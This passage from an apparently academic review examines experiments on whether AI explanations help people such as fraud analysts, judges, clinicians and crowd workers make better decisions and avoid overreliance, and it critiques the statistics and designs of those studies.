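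The evidence that explanations improved decisions at all is weaker. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendation and 46% for those without help. The reported p-value of 0.02 for the 6-point gain was calculated as if about 2,000 answers were independent, but they came from 84 people. If answers from the same person had a correlation of just 0.05, the p-value would be closer to 0.1.

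The prediction test is also flawed because participants knew the true fat content. They could have ignored the explanations and always given the true answer, which would have matched the AI's answer about 75% of the time. They matched it only 64% of the time, perhaps because they looked for errors where there were none. Hase and Bansal's method, in which the model is wrong in half of the cases, would have removed this shortcut and made the score easier to interpret.

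Buçinca and colleagues think the two tests gave different results because they require different amounts of attention. Someone predicting the AI has little choice but to study the explanation, whereas someone deciding about a meal can just glance at the recommendation. People found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding when predicting the AI. When deciding for themselves, they may have skipped that effort, assumed that a list of ingredients meant the AI was competent, and accepted its answer.

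A small follow-up fits this account. Eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to engage with the explanation. Eight preferred the similar meals, like the people in the prediction test and unlike those who had decided in silence. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, are too few to settle the matter. Some also accepted wrong recommendations more readily with similar meals, contrary to the main experiment.

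### What a good score is worth

Baer and colleagues argue that an explanation should at least enable people to predict the model, because one that fails to do this in a simple setting is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. The house-price experiment is evidence against this claim, since intervals improved people's estimates but not their predictions of the AI. Nearest neighbours could have the same effect for the loan clerk, since the outcomes of past borrowers may improve her decision even if she learns nothing about the model from them. So a poor score in a simulation test is not enough reason to discard an explanation.

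A good score matters most when a person's aim depends on the model's behaviour. A rejected borrower wants to know what the model will predict for his next application, so counterfactual simulation comes close to testing what he needs. The same is true of an auditor who wants to know whether the model would treat an otherwise identical applicant differently because of her race.

The clerk has to understand the model and then notice where it departs from what she knows about borrowers. The explanations that improved understanding in Wang and Yin's recidivism experiment may not have helped people notice where the model departed from what they knew.

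Researchers could check how closely the steps are connected by giving the same people both tests and seeing whether those who predict the model best also reject the most wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues' two experiments can't show this because different people took part in each. Röber and colleagues had everyone estimate prices with the AI's help and then predict its valuations, so their data could at least show whether the people who predicted the AI best also made the best use of it.

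## Trials and interviews with professionals

Wang and Yin's results suggest that people need to know something about a task before feature contributions help them much. If so, contributions should help professionals, who know far more about their work than crowd workers know about the tasks they are given. A fraud analyst who sees that the delivery address raised a payment's risk score can judge whether the address is suspicious. However, she may need the explanation less, because she would have checked the address anyway.

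In most trials with professionals, adding explanations to the model's output did not clearly improve decisions, and one group of judges ended up ignoring the counterfactuals they were shown. This is evidence against the idea that explanations are more useful to people with more knowledge. But many of the groups were very small, and the best-known experiment on fraud shows how much results depend on the experiment's design.

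### Three fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with three experienced analysts who screened payments for an online retailer. The analysts approve or decline the payments that the retailer's model is least certain about. In the experiment, they reviewed past payments whose outcomes were already known. They first saw only the details of each payment, then the details and the model's risk score, and finally the details, the score and an explanation.

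The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each listed the six largest feature contributions in ordinary words, with red for those that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it. All three looked the same on the screen, so the analysts could tell them apart only by their content.

| What analysts saw | Fraud caught | Genuine payments declined | Accuracy | Seconds per payment |
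|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 35.9% | 15.7% | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 25.0% | 19.6% | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 27.0% | 10.1% | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 25.6% | 12.7% | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 31.1% | 12.0% | 59.7% | 45.7 |

The analysts were slowest and most accurate without the model. Seeing its score cut their time by a quarter but lowered their accuracy by 11 points (p = 0.08, significant at the 10% threshold Jesus and colleagues used). Adding explanations recovered between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy. These gains of 5.5 to 8.7 points over the score alone were not statistically significant, but the experiment was designed to detect differences of 15 points.

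Of the three methods, analysts rated TreeInterpreter most favourably. They made their fastest but least accurate decisions with it. They rated LIME worst for speed and were slowest with it. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of them, so analysts kept seeing much the same list. The methods also differed in which features they identified as important. For the same payment, LIME and TreeInterpreter had fewer than a quarter of their listed features in common.

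### The same task with a more realistic design

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024), which shares four authors with the first paper, returned to this task with a design closer to the analysts' real work. This time there was no evidence that the explanations helped. According to *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), the comparison was with analysts who saw only the model's prediction, and none of LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter improved on the prediction alone.

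Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from the earlier ones. The accuracy results differ less than this suggests, because the gains in the first experiment could have been due to chance. But Jesus and colleagues had listed among their main findings that every explainer improved accuracy over the score alone, which a company could easily have taken as a reason to install one. The second experiment removes that reason. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, although Chen and Talwalkar come close to saying so.

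Amarasinghe and colleagues blame seemingly trivial design choices and call for experiments whose tasks, data, users and metrics match the intended use. The first experiment had the right users, but its results show how much the other design choices can matter.

Jesus and colleagues selected payments so that about half were fraudulent, which is probably far more than analysts normally see. If only 10% had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught fraud and declined genuine payments at the same rates as in the table, they would have been right 79% of the time with the payment details alone, 75% with the score, and between 81% and 84% with explanations. The payment details alone gave the best accuracy in the experiment, but in this case they would do worse than any of the explanations. Analysts might behave differently if fraud were rarer, but a ranking that depends this much on the sample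 is a poor basis for choosing a design.

Accuracy is also a questionable metric here. If 10% of payments were fraudulent, an analyst who approved everything would be right 90% of the time and beat every group in the table. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, although they cost a retailer different amounts. Out of 1,000 payments, analysts with LIME would miss about 9 more frauds than analysts with the details alone, but wrongly decline about 51 fewer genuine payments. LIME would therefore save money only if a missed fraud cost less than about six times as much as a wrongly declined payment.

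The comparisons between stages are also flawed, because the percentages in the table imply that 46% of payments were fraudulent in the first stage and 53% in the second. Since the analysts approved roughly three-quarters of all payments, the larger share of genuine payments in the first stage made them look more accurate there. If half the payments in each stage had been fraudulent, showing the score would have reduced accuracy by about 7 points instead of 11.

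The stages also came in a fixed order, so the analysts had more practice by the time they saw explanations. That practice could explain some of the improvement over the score alone and some of the time saved since the first stage. The study had no control condition with random explanations.

### A larger experiment on the same kind of work

A newer experiment avoids several of these problems. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from real payments and four public datasets on subjects such as credit and maternal health. Each participant saw some cases with an explanation and some without, in random order. Every screen showed the model's score in the same layout, so only the explanation varied.

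The explanations were eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they treated a missing feature. Two versions can both describe a model correctly and still disagree on the size, or even the direction, of a feature's contribution. In the loan example, the applicant's income of 30 thousand contributed +0.5 towards default because the calculation replaced a missing income with the average of 40 thousand. If it had used zero instead, the same income would contribute −1.5, which points towards repayment, and the contribution of missed payments would grow from +1.2 to +1.8.

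None of the eight versions made people's decisions more accurate than giving no explanation, but explanations consistently made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a serious risk of automation bias. The added confidence is a warning sign, but people can become more confident without changing any decisions. Showing automation bias would require evidence that people followed the model's wrong predictions more often when they saw explanations.

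The experiment could also have missed a useful benefit. If the reviews were split equally among the eight versions and the control, each had about 415. At an accuracy of around 70%, the smallest difference that a comparison between one version and the control would reliably detect is about 9 percentage points, or somewhat less because the same people saw both. The main analysis also pools professionals with other participants. All three fraud experiments involved researchers from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Feedzai has little reason to exaggerate a negative result, but results from another company's analysts would be useful.

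### Doctors and tutors

Recent work with clinicians has produced similar results. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a trial in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses for forty patients without AI, with an AI-recommended dose, and with both a recommended dose and an explanation. Accuracy, measured against doses chosen by an expert panel, improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

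Dermatologists are more expert than the primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analysed data on dermatologists that Chanda and colleagues published in 2024, and found that advice with an explanation did not improve on advice alone. Having the dermatologists and the AI judge cases independently, then combining their answers with a rule, worked better and raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

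Across four datasets, this method beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse only on Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where unaided people were barely better than chance. That makes sense, since an independent opinion helps only if the person has some skill. Professionals usually do, so asking for their opinion before they see the AI's may use their knowledge better than asking them to check an explanation.

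Knowledge can also make people reject good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people, some of them experienced tutors, judged whether a tutor had praised a student correctly. They had help from versions of GPT-4, the best of which was right 88% of the time. Non-tutors followed the advice more consistently, and it made them more accurate. Experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions and improved much less. Written explanations made people more likely to accept both good and bad advice, while highlighting parts of the text did not.

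### Highlights that felt helpful

Chen and Talwalkar discuss the fraud results alongside an experiment on matching documents. An editor who needs a reviewer for a scientific paper may get a list of candidates from a model, with a score for how well each candidate's past work fits the paper. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what else would help the editor choose.

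The 271 participants were American crowd workers, not editors. They read a short summary and picked which of three news articles it summarized. In the hard questions, the articles were on the same topic and differed only in details. The article the model scored highest was correct in only a third of these questions, so following the model was no better than picking at random.

People who saw only the scores answered 46.6% of the hard questions correctly. With SHAP highlights, which coloured the words that had raised or lowered an article's score, they got 35.2% right. With highlights from BERTSum, a program that picks out an article's key sentences, they got 36.7% right and took longer. Both drops in accuracy were statistically significant. Yet in every group that saw highlights, most people called them helpful. Chen and Talwalkar write that the highlights made people more confident, but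 people were asked about helpfulness, and they can find a tool helpful without being surer of their answers.

Kim and colleagues also designed highlights for this particular task. For each sentence in the summary, the software marked the most similar sentences in each article, using a separate colour for each. With the better-performing version, people got 58.6% of the hard questions right and took 33 seconds on each, compared with 42 seconds for people who saw only scores.

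One summary, about a volcano in Chile, shows why. The detail that identified the right article was that rivers had risen, which the task-specific highlights marked clearly and SHAP did not. SHAP explains the model's score, and if that score can't distinguish the articles, even a faithful explanation of it won't help a reader do so. The task-specific highlights help people compare the documents for themselves rather than explaining the model.

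However, the task suited the highlights especially well. The researchers had edited summaries where necessary so that one detail appeared in only one article, and the highlights are designed to find that kind of match. When an editor chooses a reviewer, there is rarely a single right answer or a sentence that reveals it. The experiment gives good reason to design displays around the decision, but it doesn't show that these highlights would help editors.

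### How judges read counterfactuals

Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight sitting state judges in the United States for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* All worked in courts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants awaiting trial from 1 to 6 on the risk of a new arrest and the risk of missing a court date. It calculates the scores from nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record. A table set by local officials then turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release with monthly phone calls.

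The judges thought aloud as they decided realistic but invented cases. After each decision, they saw a list of single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient. The researchers then asked the judges whether they wanted to revise their decision.

At first, the judges took the hypothetical changes as real. One saw a counterfactual with one missed court date instead of two and thought the defendant's record had been updated. Several were baffled that some changes made a defendant more risky while others made the same defendant less risky. Others wanted to know what a hypothetical pending charge was for, since they would treat a violent offence quite differently from a minor one. The tool treats all pending charges alike, so there was no answer. Here the judges' knowledge made the explanation harder to use, since a crowd worker might never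 have asked that question.

This misreading could lead a judge to detain someone over a conviction that never happened. Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges stopped considering them, saying that their job was to decide about the actual defendant. One felt more certain that the original decision had been right.

Yacoby and colleagues tried to fix this after the first four interviews. They gave the other four judges a live presentation on what counterfactuals mean and how to use them. These judges could explain the idea back, but they behaved like the first four when they reached the cases.

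The paper suggests that legal training is the cause. Judges often reason about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, such as whether a victim would still have been hurt if a driver had slowed down. The counterfactuals in the experiment instead changed a defendant's past record, which he could no longer affect and which has nothing to do with what he did this time. This explanation is plausible, but the procedure may also have contributed, because showing a judge new information and asking whether she wants to revise her decision tends to suggest that something about the case has changed.

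The judges may also have had good reason to ignore the counterfactuals, which describe how sensitive the tool is to changes in its inputs. Several judges said they gave the tool's scores little weight and cared more about the details of the charge, whether there was a victim, and the defendant's history. Someone who barely uses a recommendation gains little from learning that a small change would have reversed it. But some of these judges also described deferring to the tool, particularly when its scores were extreme, so their accounts may understate its influence.

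One judge could imagine using counterfactuals. This judge would start to question the tool if a single change moved its recommendation by several steps. The judge might also use a counterfactual at a hearing. For example, if a defendant had missed court years ago but had since been through treatment, it would be useful to know what the tool would recommend without the old absence. Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges ask about particular changes like this one, instead of giving them a list, so that they choose the hypothetical and know why it matters.

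Heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff were much more enthusiastic about feature contributions in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study from 2026. They found SHAP charts quick to read, and many said the explanations matched their clinical experience. One was pleased to see the blood test they expected at the top. Some were confused by the axes and units, and participants asked for the normal range of each measurement so they could interpret a patient's value. But people may like an explanation because it agrees with them, and the interviews didn't test whether SHAP improved anyone's decisions.

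### What a few professionals can show

Yacoby and colleagues recruited eight judges in two states through direct requests and word of mouth, and all eight made the same mistake on first seeing these counterfactuals. If they had been a random sample, one could be 95% confident that at least 69% of judges would make that mistake. The sample wasn't random, but a mistake all eight made is unlikely to be rare.

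Interviews can also reveal aspects of a workplace that nobody thought to include in an experiment. One judge reported being asked to follow the tool's recommendations so that researchers could evaluate it. A member of the research team who had attended the training remembered a weaker instruction, that judges kept full discretion but nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. How judges understand such an instruction could affect their decisions more than any explanation on the screen.

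An average effect is much harder to measure with a small group. Suppose the benefit of explanations varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With three analysts, the 95% interval for the average benefit would extend about 12 points in either direction, however many payments each of them reviewed. With 37, it would extend less than 2 points if each person reviewed enough cases. Jesus and colleagues' statistical tests treat the payments as the sample, so they provide evidence about these three analysts but very little about analysts in general.

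Crowd experiments can recruit the hundreds of people needed to detect modest effects and can randomly assign each person to a display. Kim and colleagues could show that SHAP highlights did harm because they had about 54 people in each group. But crowd workers lack the habits that come with a job, such as a sense of how common fraud is or a belief about what a judge may consider. An effect measured on crowd workers may disappear or reverse among professionals.

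Because professionals have little time to take part in studies, Chen and Talwalkar recommend screening explanations before testing them on people. Their method trains a second model on the same information a user would see, such as the payment, the score and the explanation, and checks how well it predicts the right answer. If adding the explanation doesn't improve the predictions, the explanation probably contains little that an analyst could use. In a test at Feedzai, the method's results agreed with the negative results from the analysts. But the method can't show how people will interpret the display, so it would not have revealed that judges would mistake a hypothetical arrest for a real one.

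## Why task knowledge should matter: theory and think-aloud evidence

The trials with professionals gave little support to the idea that explanations are more useful to people who know more about the task. But there is a good argument that people need some of this knowledge to benefit from explanations at all. A loan clerk, for example, has to compare an explanation with her own beliefs about borrowers to see where the model goes wrong.

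In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), Chen, Feng and colleagues formalized this argument as theorems. Other researchers think that people often know enough to check an explanation but don't consider checking worth the effort. Each view fits some of the evidence.

### Three things a clerk might learn

Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish the true answer, the model's prediction and the model's error. The true answer for a case $x$ is $f(x)$, which in the clerk's case is whether the borrower will repay. The model's prediction is $g(x)$. The error $z(x)$ is 1 when $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ differ and 0 when they match. On a chart of borrowers, the task decision boundary separates people who repay from people who default, and the model decision boundary separates people the model predicts will repay from people it predicts will default. The model is wrong about everyone who falls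 between the two boundaries.

In the loan model, the score is zero when

$$\text{income} = 4 + 12 \times \text{missed payments},$$

so the model predicts default for anyone with 3 missed payments who earns less than 40 thousand. Suppose that such people in fact repay whenever they earn more than 28 thousand. The model is then wrong about everyone with 3 missed payments who earns between 28 and 40 thousand, including the applicant on the clerk's screen, who earns 30. A counterfactual would show her that an income of 41 thousand changes the prediction. This helps her locate the model's line at 40, but it gives her no hint that the true line is at 28.

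The theorems generalise this example. An explanation can help people work out the model's prediction when they can't see it. If they can see it, they can't learn anything more about the true answer or the model's errors from an explanation that comes from the model alone, unless they have intuitions about the task. So without such intuitions, a person working with an AI can't achieve what researchers call complementary performance, which means doing better than both the AI alone and the person alone.

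Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an alien that sorts articles by topic but understands no human language. If the display highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but not whether that association is correct.

### Where the argument holds and where it doesn't

The proof assumes that the explanation comes only from the model. Feature contributions and counterfactuals do, but nearest neighbours shown with their outcomes don't. Borrower C in the earlier table repaid although the model predicted default, which is a fact about borrowers that even the alien could learn something from. The theorems therefore don't cover this kind of explanation, which is one of the most common, or written explanations that teach people about the task.

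The proof also assumes that the model's prediction is the best it can give. But a prediction of just "default" or "repay" leaves out the model's confidence, which an explanation may reveal. Suppose that half of all cases are far from the model's borderline, where it is right 85% of the time, and half are near it, where it is right 55% of the time. A clerk who knows nothing about lending can learn from a counterfactual which cases are near the borderline, so she knows more about when the model is likely to be wrong, contrary to the theorem.

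She still can't make better decisions alone, because a prediction that is right 55% of the time beats a guess. Her best strategy is to follow the model every time and be right in 70% of cases. But if she can refer the close cases to a colleague who is right 75% of the time, the two of them will be right in 80%. Without the explanation, she could only refer every case, which would give 75% accuracy, or none, which would give 70%. So the theorem's claim about errors is too strong, but its conclusion about accuracy holds for someone who must decide alone and sees only explanations of the model.

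A third assumption is that people make perfect use of the information they have. On tasks where people already know how to find the true answer, such as recognising objects, the theorem implies that explanations have no practical use once they can see the prediction. But people get tired and skip steps, so an explanation might still save them work.

### From 70% to 85%

Suppose an AI chooses between two options and is right in 70 of 100 cases. A user who can't tell its wrong answers from its right ones does best by accepting them all, which makes her right 70 times. If she instead rejects 30 answers at random because she knows the AI errs 30% of the time, she can expect to accept 49 right answers and reject 9 wrong ones, which makes her right 58 times.

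Explanations help another user spot 15 of the AI's 30 errors. She rejects those answers, and since there are only two options, she is right each time. She accepts the rest and scores 85.

This assumes that she never raises a false alarm. If $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $h$ the share of its errors that she catches, and $m$ the share of its right answers that she wrongly rejects, her accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)h - am.$$

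With $a = 0.7$ and $h = 0.5$, wrongly rejecting 10% of the right answers lowers her score from 85% to 78%. Rejecting 20% lowers it to 71%, and beyond about 21% she would score higher by accepting every answer. If the AI were right 90% of the time, that limit would be under 6%, so people need more reliable reasons to reject answers as models improve.

The second user therefore needs beliefs about the task that lead her to object more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe two kinds of belief, those about relevance (whether a feature should count at all) and those about mechanism (how it should affect the answer). The lender who knows that seasonal workers catch up on their payments in spring has a belief about mechanism.

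Mistaken beliefs about which evidence matters can lead people to reject correct predictions. Someone judging hotel reviews might reject a prediction because the model relied on the word "Chicago", which seems irrelevant. In one dataset, though, the word was a real clue, because the fake reviews were about Chicago hotels and people who invent a review tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. An explanation could in principle teach people this, but highlighting a word doesn't show why it matters. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest adding how accurate the model has been when it relied on that word, which would give some help even to someone with no knowledge of the task.

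### Hiding the names of the features

Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 from two facts, age and education. Each person saw eight invented cases, with the AI's prediction and a note of which fact had influenced it more. For 106 of the participants, the facts were labelled "feature A" and "feature B", so they could hardly use what they knew about incomes. This group agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who saw the real names (p < 0.001).

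This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about explanations. Half of the predictions contradicted what a person would expect from the education shown, so people who ignored the predictions and relied on education would have agreed with the AI about half the time. The cases had no true answers, so the experiment couldn't measure over-reliance. Every participant also saw explanations.

A more useful comparison involves 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income. When the prediction matched what the education suggested, they agreed with it in 127 of 140 decisions (90.7%) if the explanation named education and 117 of 140 (83.6%) if it named age (p = 0.017). The predictions were the same, so the difference probably comes from the explanations. When the prediction contradicted the education, agreement fell to 25% or less. Agreement therefore depended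 mostly on whether the prediction fit people's beliefs, and only a little on the explanation. The paper acknowledges that the experiment doesn't directly validate the theorems.

### What an ideal user could gain

Guo and colleagues start from the opposite extreme, an ideal user who knows exactly how often each kind of applicant repays. For each application $x$, this user picks the decision $a$ with the best expected score. If $u(a, s)$ is the score for decision $a$ when the truth is $s$, the ideal user's average score is

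$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s) \mid X = x\bigr]\Bigr].$$

Software calculates an explanation from the application and the prediction, so an ideal user, who has already used all the information in both, can gain nothing from it. If explanations improve real people's decisions, it is because people miss some of the information in the application.

This lets researchers work out how much decisions could improve. Let $R_\varnothing$ be the score of someone who knows only the overall repayment rate and gives the same answer every time. The difference $R_X - R_\varnothing$ is the most that anyone could gain from considering the individual cases. For example, if 60% of borrowers repay and the ideal user is right 80% of the time, the limit is 20 points. If an ideal user who saw only the clerks' own decisions would be right 74% of the time, an explanation could add at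 most 6 points. A 3-point gain in a trial, though small, would then be half of what was possible.

Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, explanations raised accuracy. Without them, people's decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement, so there was plenty of room for improvement. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. According to the re-analysis, most of these explanations added almost no useful information to what people's decisions already reflected.

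Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted this failure. That is plausible, but they did the calculation after the results were known. The method also can't predict how people will react to a display. For example, the random heat maps raised accuracy on hotel reviews even though they contained no useful information.

The two theories imply that an explanation of the model alone can't improve the decisions of someone who knows nothing about the task, and that no explanation can improve those of someone who already makes perfect use of the case. Any gain must therefore go to people between these extremes. This fits the earlier suggestion that explanations help most when people know enough to check them but still need them, though neither theory predicts where in that range the gain is largest.

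### What people said as they decided

Chen, Liao and colleagues, a separate group, asked 26 people to think aloud while using explanations. Participants either judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 or guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each decided 16 cases alone, then decided them again with an AI that was correct on ten of them. For half of the cases, participants saw feature-based explanations from LIME, shown as bars or highlighted words. For the other half, they saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

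Participants overrode the AI in three main ways:

- They had a strong feeling about the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods earn well and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- They used their beliefs about particular features to find fault with the explanation, for example because it gave age too much weight.
- They saw signs that the AI was unreliable, such as mistakes on similar cases or bars that pointed almost equally in both directions.

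The first two require some knowledge of the task, as the theory of relevance and mechanism suggests. The third often doesn't.

| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI with feature-based explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| AI with similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |

When shown similar cases, people did better than they did alone and better than the AI. The improvement over working alone was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) and nearly significant for income (p = 0.07), but according to the paper, these figures call for caution because the sample was small.

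In the paper's counts, similar cases had an advantage over feature-based explanations only when the AI was wrong. People then gave the right final answer 34 times out of 78 with similar cases and 16 times out of 78 with feature-based explanations. When the AI was right, they did so 114 times out of 130 with each kind of explanation.

Feature-based explanations seem to have made people doubt answers they had got right on their own. In eight income cases, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. In five of these they said they had only a weak sense of the answer, and in the other three they agreed with the explanation after looking at only some of the features. Participants made the same switch in ten biography cases, and in four of those they accepted the prediction even though they disagreed with the explanation. Some also said the coloured words distracted them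 from reading the biography.

Similar cases interfered less, because people could look at the case first and consult the neighbours afterwards. People also learned from the neighbours. One participant noticed an organisation in both the biography and a neighbour, learned that it had to do with teaching, and switched from "psychologist" to "teacher".

The AI's record on the neighbours was probably the most important clue. This table covers the 78 cases in which the AI was wrong and people saw neighbours:

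| AI's predictions for the two neighbours | Cases | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 9 |

In the 130 cases where the AI was right, it was never wrong about both neighbours. Someone who knew nothing about incomes could therefore have chosen the other answer when the AI was wrong about both neighbours, and followed the AI otherwise. This rule would have been right on 75% of the income cases, more often than the participants were. So although the paper stresses intuition, people could have got much of the benefit of similar cases without it, because the true answers on the screen gave them information about the task. The rule might work less well elsewhere, since there were so few cases.

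The study had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so the predictions alone may have caused some of the over-reliance. Nearly three-quarters of the participants used machine-learning tools often or called themselves experts, and they may have been unusually quick to see an AI's mistakes on similar cases as a warning.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

People sometimes accept wrong advice that they could easily have recognised as wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check the AI by weighing the effort against the benefit of being right. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough.

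A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and each right answer earns 10 cents. Checking every answer would earn 2 cents more per question than always accepting, so it is worthwhile only if the effort feels like less than 2 cents. In general, if a right answer earns $r$ and checking costs $c$, people should check when

$$(1-a)\,r > c.$$

Finding the way out of a large maze might feel like losing 5 cents, so people will accept the AI's answer without checking it. If the screen highlights the AI's route, following the line by eye might feel like losing only half a cent. One time in five the route is wrong and the person has to solve the maze after all, which brings the average to 1.5 cents, low enough to make checking worthwhile. In a small maze, where solving it feels like losing half a cent, people would check anyway, so highlighting the route changes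 nothing.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions on 731 people in five experiments. They chose mazes because solving them takes no domain knowledge. Each maze had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its highlighted route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares, with or without the highlighted route. As predicted, the route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes and made no difference in the smallest. It was also predicted to help in the medium mazes, but no difference appeared there. Without the route, people relied on wrong advice more in medium mazes than in small ones, which suggests they were responding to the effort required.

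The other experiments varied how hard explanations were to check and how much people earned for right answers. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", are harder to check against a maze than a coloured line. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to check. Over-reliance also fell when right answers earned more money. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

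These results show that task knowledge isn't enough. Everyone knows that a route can't go through a wall, but people still accepted such routes when checking took too much work. Knowledge may still be necessary, since everyone in the experiments had all they needed. It may also make checking easier. An experienced lender can judge in seconds whether a bar makes sense, while a novice would have to find out how missed payments relate to default.

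Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because a route through a wall proves that the AI has made a mistake, whereas no feature contribution can prove that a prediction of default is wrong. Fok and Weld have argued that explanations rarely help decisions unless people can use them to verify the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues disagree, arguing that even a general warning that a model is unreliable can help by leading people to use what they know. The clerk has few chances to verify advice about borrowers, so this second kind of help is probably more realistic for her.

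### Loan officers who didn't see the value of an explanation

The cost-benefit account assumes that people can roughly judge what an explanation is worth to them. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with participants who acted as loan officers. In a secondary experiment, they predicted whether an applicant had repaid a loan. The applicant had been out of work for two years, and an AI had labelled them "high risk". Participants could bid for a one-line explanation that named the main feature behind the label.

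Participants then received a free private note saying that the applicant had spent the two-year gap on an accredited training programme, whereas the AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that the person had lost a job. They then bid for the explanation again. The note makes the explanation more useful, because participants should discount the label if the gap caused it and keep believing it otherwise.

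Suppose the gap caused the label in half of such cases. With the note, a participant might expect a 70% chance of repayment if the gap was the cause and 30% if it wasn't. The explanation would then raise her best possible accuracy from 50% to 70%. Before she had the note, she might have put the chances at 40% and 30%, so she would have predicted default regardless of the explanation.

People's bids should therefore have risen after the note. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, a summary of the research, reports that they fell by 25.6%. Bids rose only among participants who had been guided through the reasoning, where the increase was 23.7%. Perhaps the others felt they had nothing left to learn because the note had already explained the gap.

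Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, so some of the fall may come from bidding twice. The comparison with the guided participants is more reliable. The registered plan (Chan 2025, *Value of AI Explanations*) was to randomly assign 1,000 people to receive the guidance or not, and to see the explanation before or after their final prediction. An explanation seen afterwards could satisfy only their curiosity, so comparing the two timings would help separate curiosity from usefulness.

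These participants had the kind of knowledge that the theory of Chen, Feng and colleagues requires, but they didn't see that this knowledge made the explanation valuable. This is a problem for designers who show explanations only on request, since the people who could use them best may not open them. However, someone who bids low may still use an explanation well once it is on the screen, and Chan reports that the explanations improved accuracy.

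In the main experiment, some people apparently avoided explanations because they expected to feel obliged to act on them, a separate reason from knowledge or effort. Participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real loan of $10,000. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk predictions, but only about 45% chose to see explanations when offered them. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see predictions and more likely to avoid explanations, especially if the explanations might involve race or gender. This difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic details. When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-white, participants more often overrode its profitable recommendation.

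### Which results each account predicts

The limits that Guo and colleagues calculate show when explanations could help, but not who will benefit. The accounts based on knowledge and effort make predictions about that, which can be compared with results from this and earlier sections.

| Result | Does task knowledge predict it? | Does effort predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions helped on recidivism, but many explanations failed on forests | Yes | Only if checking takes more effort on forests |
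| Explanations reduced over-reliance in large mazes but not in small ones | No | Yes |
| Similar cases exposed more errors than feature-based explanations did | Only if the true answers supply knowledge | Only if similar cases are easier to check |
| Explanations seemed to help with exam problems people couldn't solve, but not with ones they knew | Only if the explanations teach something | Yes |
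| Professionals gained little from explanations | No, unless they already knew enough to do without them | Only if judging the case takes them no more effort than checking the explanation |
| Random heat maps raised accuracy on hotel reviews | No | No |
| Loan officers bid less for an explanation that had become more useful | No | No |

The effort account fits more of these results, partly because it is flexible. Outside the maze tasks, researchers have seldom measured how much effort checking takes, so one can nearly always suppose that it took too much. The knowledge account is easier to refute, and the mixed results with professionals count against its simple form. Random heat maps probably worked by making the AI look more credible, which neither account includes.

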